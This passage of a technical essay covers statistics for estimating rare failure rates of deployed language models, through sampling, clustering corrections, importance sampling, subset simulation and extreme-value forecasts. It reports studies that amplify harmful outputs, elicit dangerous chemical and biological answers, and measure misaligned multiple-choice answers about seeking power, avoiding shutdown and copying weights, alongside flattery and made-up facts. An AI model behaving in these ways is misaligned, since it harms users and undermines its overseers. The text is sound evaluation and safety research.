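| 12 | 4.3 million |
| 5 | 470,000 |

Detecting a 50% increase in the failure rate, from 10 to 15, takes more than three times as many turns as detecting a doubling. Confirming that an update has halved the rate takes twice as many turns as detecting that one has doubled it. If failures are ten times rarer, every figure in the table is ten times larger.

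If the developer has already graded 700,000 turns from the old version, about 177,000 from the new one are enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate. This works only if the old turns still represent current traffic, which the developer can't establish from the old sample alone.

Developers also track many kinds of failure at once. With 20 independent categories and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one category appears to change when none has. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers Holm's correction for this and applies it to every comparison, including those the user might not have reported. Holm's method compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with a threshold of 5%/20, or 0.25%, the next smallest with 5%/19, and so on. At the 0.25% threshold, detecting a doubling from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000 turns takes about 448,000 turns per version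 instead of 235,000.

### When failures cluster

All the sample sizes so far assume that turns fail independently. That is probably false for turns in one conversation, for several answers to one prompt, and for the thousands of similar requests that a heavy user may send. If one turn in such a group fails, the others are more likely to fail too, so failure counts vary more than the binomial model predicts. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion.

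For groups of m turns each, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than the binomial model implies by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two turns from the same group. For rare failures, ρ is almost exactly the chance that a second turn from a group fails, given that the first one did. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. A sample of 300,000 turns in 30,000 conversations is then equivalent to only about 81,000 independent turns, and the number of turns needed to detect a doubling rises from 235,000 to 870,000.

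Correlations of this size occur in real evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how much clustering widened the standard errors of Anthropic models' benchmark scores. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. That implies a design effect of 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05. These are accuracy scores, and rare failures in conversations may be more or less strongly correlated.

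Kim and colleagues found extreme clustering among rare errors. They took templates for school maths problems, varied the names and numbers, and recorded which variants a model got wrong. In one template about sugar and water, 86% of the errors by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small open model, came from variants with exactly one cup of water. The model tended to convert the cup into 16 teaspoons, which the problem did not call for. If a company's software sent such a template to a model thousands of times a day, a single change in the numbers could cause many failures. The models were small and the templates artificial, so the 86% figure can't be assumed to apply to ordinary traffic.

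Evaluators can estimate the design effect directly from the failures they have found. If Kc is the number of failures in group c, Miller's formula for the clustered standard error simplifies, when failures are rare, to:

standard error ≈ √(Σ Kc²) / n, and design effect ≈ Σ Kc² / Σ Kc

Suppose 100,000 turns contain 10 failures, six from one user and one each from four others. The squared counts per user sum to 36 + 4 = 40, so the design effect is 40 / 10 = 4 and the standard error is 6.3 per 100,000 instead of 3.2. Grouping the same data by conversation might show no clustering at all, if the heavy user's six failures happened in six different conversations. Evaluators should therefore group turns at the highest level at which they expect dependence, which for most products is the user or the customer account.

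Williams and colleagues graded one turn per sampled conversation, which removes the clustering within conversations but not the clustering within users. Their error bars assume independence, but some of the changes they report are large enough to remain significant after a correction for clustering. Hateful content rose from 17.8 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2 to 39.0 in GPT-5.4. If the listed sample sizes of 200,000 and 700,000 are accurate, the difference is 5.6 standard errors, and with a design effect of 3.7 it would still be 2.9.

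#### The beta-binomial model and resampling

The beta-binomial model builds clustering into the probabilities themselves. Each group gets its own failure probability p, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution, and its m turns then fail independently with that probability. The parameters relate to the quantities above as follows:

r = a / (a + b)

ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

variance of a group's failure count = m × r(1 − r) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

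For a failure rate of 10 per 100,000 and ρ = 0.3, a is about 0.00023 and b about 2.33. Nearly all groups have a failure probability close to zero, and a few have a high one. An evaluator can fit a and b to the observed counts by maximum likelihood, but can't tell from only a handful of failures whether a beta distribution has the right shape.

Resampling by group, also called the cluster bootstrap, avoids that assumption. The evaluator draws whole users at random with replacement, keeping all the turns of each, until the new sample has as many users as the original. The evaluator then recalculates the failure rate, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. This works well when many users are affected. In the example above, about 37% of the resamples would leave out the heavy user, and in those the rate would be 60% lower on average.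 An interval based on five affected users is unreliable with any method, so the report should give the number of affected users as well as the number of failures.

A sample with no failures gives no information about clustering, so the evaluator has to assume a value for ρ. Suppose an evaluator finds no failures in 30,000 conversations of ten turns each, or 300,000 turns in total. If turns are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per 100,000 turns. If the turns in each conversation either all fail or all succeed, the sample has only 30,000 independent observations, and the bound rises to 10 per 100,000. With ρ = 0.3, the beta-binomial model gives a bound of 2.3 per 100,000, and dividing the sample size by the design effect gives a more cautious 3.7.

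### More prompts or more answers per prompt

Repeated answers to one prompt are a special case of clustering, and here the evaluator controls the size of the groups. The variance of a single outcome has two parts:

r(1 − r) = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)

Var(p) is the variation between prompts, since some are riskier than others, and the average of p(1 − p) is the variation among answers to the same prompt. The share that lies between prompts, Var(p) / [r(1 − r)], is the correlation ρ from the design effect. With n prompts and m answers to each, the variance of the estimated rate is:

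[Var(p) + average of p(1 − p) / m] / n

Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the variance within prompts, while sampling more prompts also reduces the variance between them. If a new prompt takes no more work than another answer to an existing prompt, one answer per prompt is always best. That condition usually holds for a developer with access to traffic, who has more prompts than anyone could grade.

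Sampling more than one answer per prompt is worthwhile when prompts are scarce or expensive, perhaps because someone has to remove private information or rebuild the files an agent was working on. If a prompt costs C times as much as an answer, the most efficient number of answers per prompt is √[C × (1 − ρ)/ρ]. With C = 10 and ρ = 0.3, that is about 5.

The best number of answers per prompt depends heavily on ρ, as the two invented models from the first section show. Both fail once in 100,000 turns. Model A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a tenth of all prompts, so ρ is about 0.00009 and, at C = 10, the best number of answers per prompt is about 333. Model B has a 1 in 2 chance of failing on 1 prompt in 50,000, so ρ is about 0.5 and the best number is 3. Asking model B each question 333 times would mostly repeat prompts that never cause a failure.

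Because ρ is unknown in advance, a pilot study has to estimate it from at least two answers per prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how small changes in wording affect benchmark scores, ran each wording once and acknowledges that it therefore could not separate random variation between runs from the effect of the wording.

Published estimates of how much variation comes from repeated answers to the same prompt differ widely between tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 12,000 lists of alternative uses for plastic bottles. Repeated answers by the same model to the same prompt accounted for 11% to 34% of the total variance, though this may include the effects of server load and unannounced version changes. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on the same benchmark questions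 and found that variation among answers was usually larger than variation between questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 questions, comparing the models question by question and averaging over many answers reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

Much of the precision in Wang's comparison comes from giving both models the same questions, because they tend to do badly on the same ones. For rare failures, running both versions on the same prompts with one answer each can reduce the variance of the estimated difference in failure rates by at most a share ρ. The reduction is up to half for two versions like model B, but negligible for two versions like model A, whose failures depend almost entirely on chance in sampling the answer.

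Some evaluators reduce randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that makes the model favour its most probable words. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under study. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 may never appear at temperature zero, so the evaluator could record a failure rate of zero for a model that fails regularly in use.

Some errors also don't shrink as the sample grows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates variation that shrinks with more prompts, wordings or repetitions from differences that come from the choice of temperature, model or scoring method. It recommends reporting how the result changes under other reasonable choices.

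### Failures of an unknown kind

So far the evaluator has known what to count. A new version may also fail in ways that nobody has defined yet, and Williams and colleagues calculated how common such a failure could be before their audit of GPT-5.4's traffic should find it. They made three assumptions before looking at the data:

- The audit finds any new kind of failure that occurs at least 10 times in the sample.
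- There are at most 10 new kinds.
- The total chance of missing any kind above the threshold should be at most 5%.

Dividing the 5% equally among 10 kinds of failure leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the rate at which a failure would have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times in the sample. Under the Poisson distribution, this requires an expected count of 20.0. With an expected count of only 10, the actual count would be lower than 10 in 46% of samples. The sample contains about 700,000 conversations, so the threshold is 20.0/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

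The audit found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4's traffic. If the assumptions hold, no new kind occurred more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000 turns. A failure just below that rate would still happen about 29,000 times in a billion turns.

The limit of 10 kinds hardly affects the threshold, which would rise only to 3.4 per 100,000 if the limit were 100. The number of occurrences needed to notice a pattern in the audit matters much more. If it took 50, the threshold would be 10 per 100,000.

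Perfect detection at 10 occurrences is a strong assumption. Suppose instead, as a simple model, that the audit independently recognises each occurrence as something new with probability d, and that one recognised occurrence is enough to detect the failure. The expected number of recognised occurrences then has to be 5.3 to keep the chance of a miss at 0.5%.

| Chance of recognising each occurrence | Chance of finding a failure that occurs exactly 10 times | Threshold, per 100,000 |
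|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 26% | 95% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 65% | 7.6 |
| 1% | 10% | 76 |

Under this model, the published threshold is about right if the auditor recognises roughly one occurrence in four. That seems plausible for a blatant failure, but much less so for a subtle one, such as a slight bias in product recommendations, which looks harmless in any single conversation. The chances of recognising each occurrence of a subtle failure are also not independent, because an auditor who overlooks it once will probably overlook it every time.

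Clustering also weakens the result. If occurrences come in groups of five from the same user, an expected count of 20 means four affected users on average. The chance of fewer than 10 occurrences then rises from 0.5% to 9% for each kind.

Only one case directly tests the audit's sensitivity. Williams and colleagues ran the audit retrospectively on simulated GPT-5.1 traffic and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking before release. They call this "limited positive evidence" because it concerns a single, relatively common failure. With one success in one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 2.5% to 100%, so the result is compatible with an audit that misses nearly all failures.

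A developer could partly test the assumption by planting ten examples of each of 59 invented kinds of failure in the sample without telling the auditors. The audit would have to find all 59 kinds to show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of such kinds, because an audit with a lower detection rate would have less than a 5% chance of finding them all (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048).

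## Estimating rates too low for direct sampling

Direct sampling takes about a million graded answers to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate. For a failure rate of 1 in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give a figure of about 100 billion in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Evaluators can avoid most of this work by deliberately making failures more common, measuring the higher rate, and correcting for the change. But the change may make only some kinds of failure more common, and the estimate can then look precise and still be far too low.

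### Importance sampling

Take a single prompt, and write p(y) for the probability that the deployed model gives the answer y. Let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it is not. The elicitation probability is then the sum of p(y) · h(y) over all possible answers. Now take a second model, called the proposal, which fails more often and gives the answer y with probability q(y). Multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

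Σ p(y) · h(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y) / q(y)] · h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the proposal, so the evaluator can estimate it by sampling N such answers, weighting each failure by p(y)/q(y), and dividing the sum of the weights by N. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failing answer that the deployed model can.

Suppose the deployed model gives one failing answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the proposal gives it with a probability of 1 in 5. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. We would expect 100 failures among 500 answers from the proposal, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million answers for the same precision.

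The gain is smaller if the proposal favours some failures over others. Yang and colleagues express the squared relative error of the estimate as:

[(1 − s)/s + χ²/s] / N

Here s is the proposal's failure rate, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of the failing answers. Suppose there are two failing answers, each with a probability of 0.00005 under the deployed model, and the proposal raises one to 0.19 and the other to 0.01. The proposal still fails one time in five, but the standard error after 500 draws is now 22.5%.

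Uneven weights are hard to avoid when answers are long. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. If the deployed model gives every token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight of that answer is 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

### Altered copies of the model

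Angell and colleagues use altered versions of the target model as proposals. They change its internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then move the altered model partway back towards the original to keep the importance weights from varying too much. With 1,000 draws for each StrongREJECT request, their estimates for five small open models generally agreed with direct estimates based on 10,000 answers. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and about 500 draws were enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in reply to leading questions. The advantage over direct sampling was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

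These comparisons can't confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000. A single failure in 10,000 answers is compatible with a rate from 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. They still report some much lower estimates. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimate that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, gives a harmful answer 5 times in a trillion. For the most dangerous of 25 rewordings of that request, they estimate 1.5 times in 1,000.

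Direct sampling supported the high estimates for reworded requests. The figure of 5 in a trillion has no such support, and the method would also give a similar figure if the altered model did not produce the original's usual way of failing. Even so, wording clearly matters a great deal, so a rate measured on one prompt is a poor guide to the rate in traffic, where users ask for the same thing in many ways.

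Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, creates the proposal by further training a copy of the model. The training uses a graded signal, such as the probability of a word that the failure requires, to make the failure more likely, and a penalty to keep the copy close to the original. The evaluator then draws new answers from the copy and weights them as before.

The researchers tested the method on 319 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. In most cases, the event was GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2 producing a particular word within 10 to 50 tokens. The researchers could check the estimates for these events because they could calculate the true probabilities from the model's next-token probabilities. For words with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million of appearing in a 50-token output from GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the true probability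 when the method used about 1,100 draws. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million draws.

Training each copy took 38,400 sampled answers, so the method is only worthwhile for very rare failures. When GPT-2 had to produce three given words in order, iterative unalignment needed about 60 times as much computation as direct sampling for an event with a probability of 1 in 400. The two methods needed similar amounts at 1 in 33,000, and at 1 in 800,000 direct sampling needed 35 times as much as iterative unalignment. These events are much simpler than a fabricated fact or a dangerous plan, and both models are tiny compared with those that companies deploy.

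### Risky prompts

Importance sampling also works on prompts. The evaluator draws them from a distribution that favours risky ones, and weights each failure by the prompt's probability in the original distribution divided by its probability in the new one. Kim and colleagues did this with their templates for school maths problems. They first chose names and numbers uniformly, then shifted probability towards the values that appeared in failures, over several rounds of sampling.

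This greatly reduces the number of answers needed when failures are concentrated in a few prompts. On one template, 81% of the failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, came from problems in which one quantity was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer answers on that template than with uniform sampling, their largest reduction.

Part of the saving comes from the study's definition of failure, which counts a problem as failed only if the majority vote over several answers is wrong. This removes scattered errors and leaves systematic ones. For one template and model, going from 4 to 16 votes raised the saving from 3.7 times to 16.4 times. Most chatbots give the user a single answer, so the saving for them would probably be smaller. The error rates in the study were around 0.01% to 0.1%, well above the 0.001% that "five-nines"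 reliability allows.

Kim and colleagues also draw a fixed share of their prompts from the original distribution. If that share is 10%, a prompt's probability under the new distribution is never less than a tenth of its original probability, so no weight can exceed 10. This limits how far one unexpected failure can distort the estimate.

In an earlier study with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) used importance sampling and other methods to estimate how often a very small language model would choose a particular next token after random text. The true rates were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. Importance sampling did better than methods that fit a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate its tail.

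ARC is still more interested in the internal methods, because importance sampling only works if it finds a failure. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

### Subset simulation

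Subset simulation replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones. If a failure is a reply of more than 6,000 tokens, every failure is also longer than 1,000 tokens and longer than 2,000. Therefore:

P(over 6,000) = P(over 1,000) × P(over 2,000, given over 1,000) × P(over 6,000, given over 2,000)

Each factor on the right may be 5% or 10%, which an evaluator can measure with about a thousand samples. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to chatbots with a program called RareTrap. It works as follows:

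1. Send 1,000 random prompts to the model and keep the 100 that get the longest replies. These set the first length threshold.
2. Make small random changes to the kept prompts, and accept a changed prompt only if its reply is still above the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
3. Repeat with higher thresholds until at least 100 of the 1,000 replies exceed the target length. Multiply the final share by 0.1 for each threshold passed on the way.

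For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, followed by the target of 6,000. The estimated failure rate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 23 per 100,000 prompts. This took 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling with the same number would have found less than one failure on average. If all the prompts were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate. The real error is probably larger because each new prompt resembles the one it came from.

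The method needs a measure of severity that rises gradually towards the failure. Eshra and colleagues used the length and repetitiveness of replies, but many failures have no such measure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent deleting important data, which either happens or does not.

The estimate also applies only to RareTrap's own prompts, which are very unlike what users write. The program turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens using a second language model, called the surrogate. Phi-4-reasoning exceeded 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts it received. The choice of surrogate changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, the rate of over-long replies from Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B was 54.5% with the model as its own surrogate and 0.93% with a small Qwen model as the surrogate.

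Eshra and colleagues stress that their results are "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often failures occur in deployment. A developer could use them to compare two versions of a model on the same artificial prompts, but couldn't multiply a rate by the number of user turns to predict the number of failures. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates they checked against direct sampling, which they did for four combinations of model and behaviour.

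### Extrapolating from models that fail more often

An evaluator can also measure a series of models that fail more often and extrapolate the trend to the deployed one. Logit path extrapolation creates such a series by blending the deployed model with a less safe variant. The blend's logits, or scores for possible next tokens, are a weighted average of the two models' logits. As the deployed model's share of the blend rises, the logarithm of the failure rate tends to fall in a roughly straight line. If the blend fails 10% of the time at a share of 40%, 1% at 60% and 0.1% at 80%, extending the line gives a predicted failure rate of 0.01% for the deployed model.

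On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and did better than importance sampling. The test covered harmful requests that the model had not complied with in 100 attempts. Each method had to separate the requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 from those that produced none. A method can do well on this test by ranking the requests correctly, even if all its estimated rates are too high or too low.

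Blending may amplify one form of a failure but miss another. Suppose a model insults users with one word once in a million answers and with another once in 100,000. If the less safe variant uses only the first word, blending makes that word more common and leaves the second word's rate unchanged. Extrapolating the line then gives an estimate of 1 in a million, although the true rate is 11 in a million.

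Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, build the series from two versions of the same model, before and after training that was meant to make a failure rarer. Let α be a position along the path between the versions, with the later version at −1 and the earlier one at 0. At positive values the path continues past the earlier version, towards more failures. The method has three steps:

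1. Amplify the failure by moving to positive values of α.
2. Locate a suitable value, α*, at which failures are common but the trend is still straight. This step uses unlabelled answers and measures how far their distribution has moved from that of the earlier version.
3. Estimate the failure rate P* and the slope s at α* from one labelled batch of about 1,000 answers, and extrapolate:

ln P(α) ≈ ln P* + (α − α*) · s

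The slope is the average rate at which the log-probability of a failing answer increases with α. The evaluator can compute it from the token probabilities of the sampled failures, without a second labelled batch at another value of α.

In the main example, a version of Qwen3-8B writes code to compare two secret tokens and fails if the code's running time could leak information about them. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers (12.1%) failed. If the slope were 1.5 (an invented figure), the estimate would be 0.121 × e^(−1.5 × 4.5), or 14 per 100,000, for the earlier version and 0.121 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or 3.2 per 100,000, for the later one.

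Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, at rates down to a few per 100,000, and found 37 within a factor of three. That is precise enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 1,000. But with an estimate of 3 per 100,000, the true rate could still be anywhere from 1 to 9, which is too wide a range to reliably show a developer whether an update has doubled the rate.

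### When the sampler misses a type of failure

In the earlier example, two failing answers each have a probability of 0.00005, so the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000. If the proposal instead gives one of them with a probability of 0.2 and the other with a probability of only 0.00001, there is a 99.5% chance that the second answer never appears in 500 draws. In that case, the evaluator sees about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.00025, and estimates the rate at 5 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 4.1 to 5.9. This estimate is half the true rate, but the evaluator can't tell that from the interval.

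In nearly all the remaining cases, the second answer appears once, with a weight of 5, and the estimate jumps to about 1,000 per 100,000. An evaluator who runs the method once will usually get an underestimate, although the method is right on average because rare, enormous overestimates balance the underestimates.

Reichherzer and colleagues found a more extreme case in practice. On one coding task, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of 12 per 100,000. Importance sampling from the amplified model gave an estimate of 1.3% of that rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2%. None of the failing programs in the direct sample had appeared in the amplified model's sample. Extrapolation from the same batch was much closer, at 1.3 times the direct rate, but it was far off on other tasks, giving 12% of the direct rate on one and five times the direct rate on another.

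Evaluators often check an importance-sampling estimate by looking at how much the weights vary. Yang and colleagues warn that this check can't establish that the proposal covers failures it has not produced. In the example above, all 100 observed weights are identical, so the check would give the best possible result.

A modest direct sample can catch the largest errors. In the coding case, the importance-sampling estimate implied only 0.03 failures in 20,000 ordinary answers. At the true rate we would expect 2.4, so a sample of that size had a 91% chance of containing at least one failure and revealing the error. A twofold error is much harder to catch, since even 100,000 answers would contain about 10 failures instead of the 5 implied by the estimate.

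If the developer has seen failures in use, it can also calculate the weight each would have under the proposal. In the two-answer example, the missed answer has 20,000 times the weight of the other, so one user report of such an answer would be enough to show that the proposal was unsuitable.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they all amplify failures in the same way. On the task where extrapolation gave 12% of the directly measured rate, two versions of importance sampling that used the same amplification gave 4% and 5.5% of that rate. An evaluator should therefore compare estimates from proposals made in different ways.

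Subset simulation can miss failures too. If a small group of prompts causes endless replies but all similar prompts get short ones, the early stages will probably discard that part of the prompt space.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in the access they need and the source of randomness they cover. The table also gives the lowest rate at which researchers have compared each method's estimates with a reference value.

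| Method | Access needed | Source of chance | Lowest rate checked | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling from altered models (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | Sampled answer | About 1 in 10,000 | Recalculate the weights or build a new proposal |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and further training | Sampled answer | About 1 in a billion, for simple word events in small models | Recalculate the weights or train a new copy |
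| Importance sampling over templates (Kim and colleagues) | Prompts and answers | Mainly the prompt | About 1 in 10,000 | Run the new version and check whether risky prompts have moved |
| Subset simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and answers | Artificial prompt | Four comparisons with direct sampling | Repeat with the same prompt distribution |
| Logit path extrapolation | Next-token scores from the model and a less safe variant | Sampled answer | About 1 in 100,000, as a ranking test | Measure a new path |
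| Amplify, Locate, Estimate (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Next-token probabilities from two versions | Sampled answer | A few in 100,000 | One batch gives rates for both versions |

Methods that cover only the sampled answer are much more useful for some models than for others. The invented model A from the first section fails once in 100,000 turns, with the risk spread over a tenth of all prompts. An evaluator could draw 1,000 prompts from traffic, take 500 answers to each from a good proposal, and estimate the overall rate with a relative standard error of about 10%. This would take 500,000 answers, compared with 10 million for direct sampling.

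With model B, whose failures all come from 1 prompt in 50,000, the same procedure would almost certainly miss the risky prompts. Finding them requires importance sampling over prompts, which requires knowing how often each prompt occurs in traffic. This is simple for templates, but nobody has an exact formula for the probability of a real user's message.

After an update, the old estimate no longer describes the deployed model, but the old answers may still help estimate the new rate. The evaluator can calculate the probability of each saved failure under the new version and use it in place of p(y) in that failure's weight. If an update halves the probability of the failing answer in the first example, from 0.0001 to 0.00005, the 100 saved failures give a new estimate of 5 per 100,000 without further sampling or labelling. Reichherzer and colleagues' extrapolation also gives the rates for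 both versions from one batch, and the ratio between the rates depends only on the slope. With the invented slope of 1.5, the earlier version fails e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as often as the later one.

Saved answers can show whether known failures have become rarer, but they contain no examples of failures the update introduced. A proposal built from the old version may also rarely sample the new version's most common failures. An evaluator who relies on saved answers alone could therefore conclude that an update has halved the failure rate when it has replaced one kind of failure with another.

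## Extrapolating the worst cases from a test set to deployment volume

An evaluator who has measured the elicitation probability of every prompt in a test set knows which is riskiest. A deployed model will receive far more prompts, and some will probably be riskier than any in the test set. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast how risky the worst of these will be.

### The highest of n draws

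Let F(t) be the share of traffic with an elicitation probability at or below a threshold t. A random prompt stays at or below t with probability F(t), and n independent prompts all do so with probability F(t)^n. Therefore:

P(at least one of n prompts exceeds t) = 1 − F(t)^n

Suppose 99.99% of prompts lie below the threshold. A test set of 1,000 prompts has only a 9.5% chance of including one above it. With 10,000 prompts the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is 99.995%, because 0.9999^100,000 is about 0.000045. The model and the average failure rate are the same in all three cases. The highest elicitation probability rises only because a larger sample is more likely to include prompts from the tail of the distribution.

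To use the formula for deployment, the evaluator needs F(t) at thresholds that no test prompt has reached.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, resembles the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent draws usually tend towards a normal distribution. If the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into any distribution at all, it must be one of three:

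- The Fréchet distribution arises when the tail is heavy, so that each new record can be many times the last.
- The reverse Weibull distribution arises when the values have an upper limit and the draws crowd up against it.
- The Gumbel distribution covers most cases in between, including exponential, normal and lognormal draws.

Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel case and, within it, a roughly exponential tail. In an exponential tail, each equal increase in the score reduces the share of prompts that score higher by the same factor. A plot of the logarithm of that share against the score is then a straight line, which the evaluator can extend past the highest test score.

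### Fitting and extending the line

Elicitation probabilities can't exceed 1, so a straight line through them would eventually give impossible values. The method therefore converts each probability p to a score with no upper limit:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of 1 in 10,000 has a score of −2.2, 50% has a score of 0.4, and 99% has a score of 4.6. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure p for each of m test prompts and convert it to a score.
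2. Take the ten highest scores. The i-th highest marks roughly the top i/m of prompts.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, by least squares, where S is the share of prompts above the score ψ.
4. For a deployment of n prompts, find the score at which S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability. (The paper prints b with the wrong sign in this formula.)

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the elicitation probability by the same factor. In an invented example with 1,000 test prompts, that factor is 0.8.

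| How rare the prompt is | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 0.001% | Test set |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | Test set |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.06% | Line |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.56 | 0.28% | Line |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.05 | 0.90% | Line |

The same line forecasts all three quantities from the first section. The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 prompts is 0.28%. This is a typical value rather than an upper limit, because the riskiest of n prompts exceeds the 1-in-n value about 63% of the time. To forecast the behaviour frequency, the evaluator chooses an elicitation probability and uses the line to find how rare prompts that reach it are. For example, about 1 prompt in 1.3 million has an elicitation probability of at least 1%. To forecast the aggregate risk, the evaluator simulates n prompts, using measured probabilities for ordinary ones and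 the line for those rarer than 1 in m, and calculates the chance that at least one answer is a failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues then calculated how likely each prompt was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models produce one fixed sentence containing the key information. Calculating this probability takes only one pass through the model, but it excludes every other wording of the same information.

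The test sets had 100 to 1,000 prompts and the simulated deployments 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which they call the log-normal method, and calculated the expected maximum from that. For worst-query risk, the average absolute log error was 1.67 with the straight line and 2.37 with the baseline. The logarithms are base 10, so these errors correspond to factors of about 47 and 235. (With natural logarithms, 1.67 would be a factor of only 5.)

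| Forecast | Straight line: log error (factor) | Log-normal: log error (factor) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.67 (47) | 2.37 (235) |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.80 (6) | 3.66 (4,500) |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.29 (19) | 2.52 (330) |
| Misaligned answers, worst-query risk | 0.06 (1.1) | 0.12 (1.3) |
| Misaligned answers, behaviour frequency | 1.05 (11) | 4.10 (12,500) |

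The typical error, a factor of 47, is large, though it fell from about 105 with 100 test prompts to 22 with 1,000. The errors were also very uneven. The paper reports 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk. If that share and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

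The last two rows come from multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. The "prompts" were 100,000 system prompts for different kinds of assistant, and the failure was choosing the misaligned answer. The errors for worst-query risk are very small partly because the probabilities are high, which leaves little room for log error. For example, a forecast of 50% when the truth is 60% has a log error of only 0.08. When no system prompt in the test set raised the probability above 50%, the straight line's log error was 0.19, or a factor of 1.5.

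Jones and colleagues also tested a more realistic definition of failure on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a keyword from the harmful instructions. For deployments of up to 10,000 prompts, the average log error of their forecasts was 0.17, again a factor of about 1.5. When the worst prompt's failure rate exceeded 50% in deployment but not in the test, they predicted this 75% of the time.

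Decisions based on the forecasts improved less. In one experiment, an evaluator with a fixed budget chose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack prompts. Choosing by the forecasts gave the better model in 63% of settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by the forecasts was right 79% of the time.

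The paper suggests that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on the plot. I think this is too optimistic. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is an extrapolation of six orders of magnitude, but the experiments covered at most three.

### Why the forecasts are often too high

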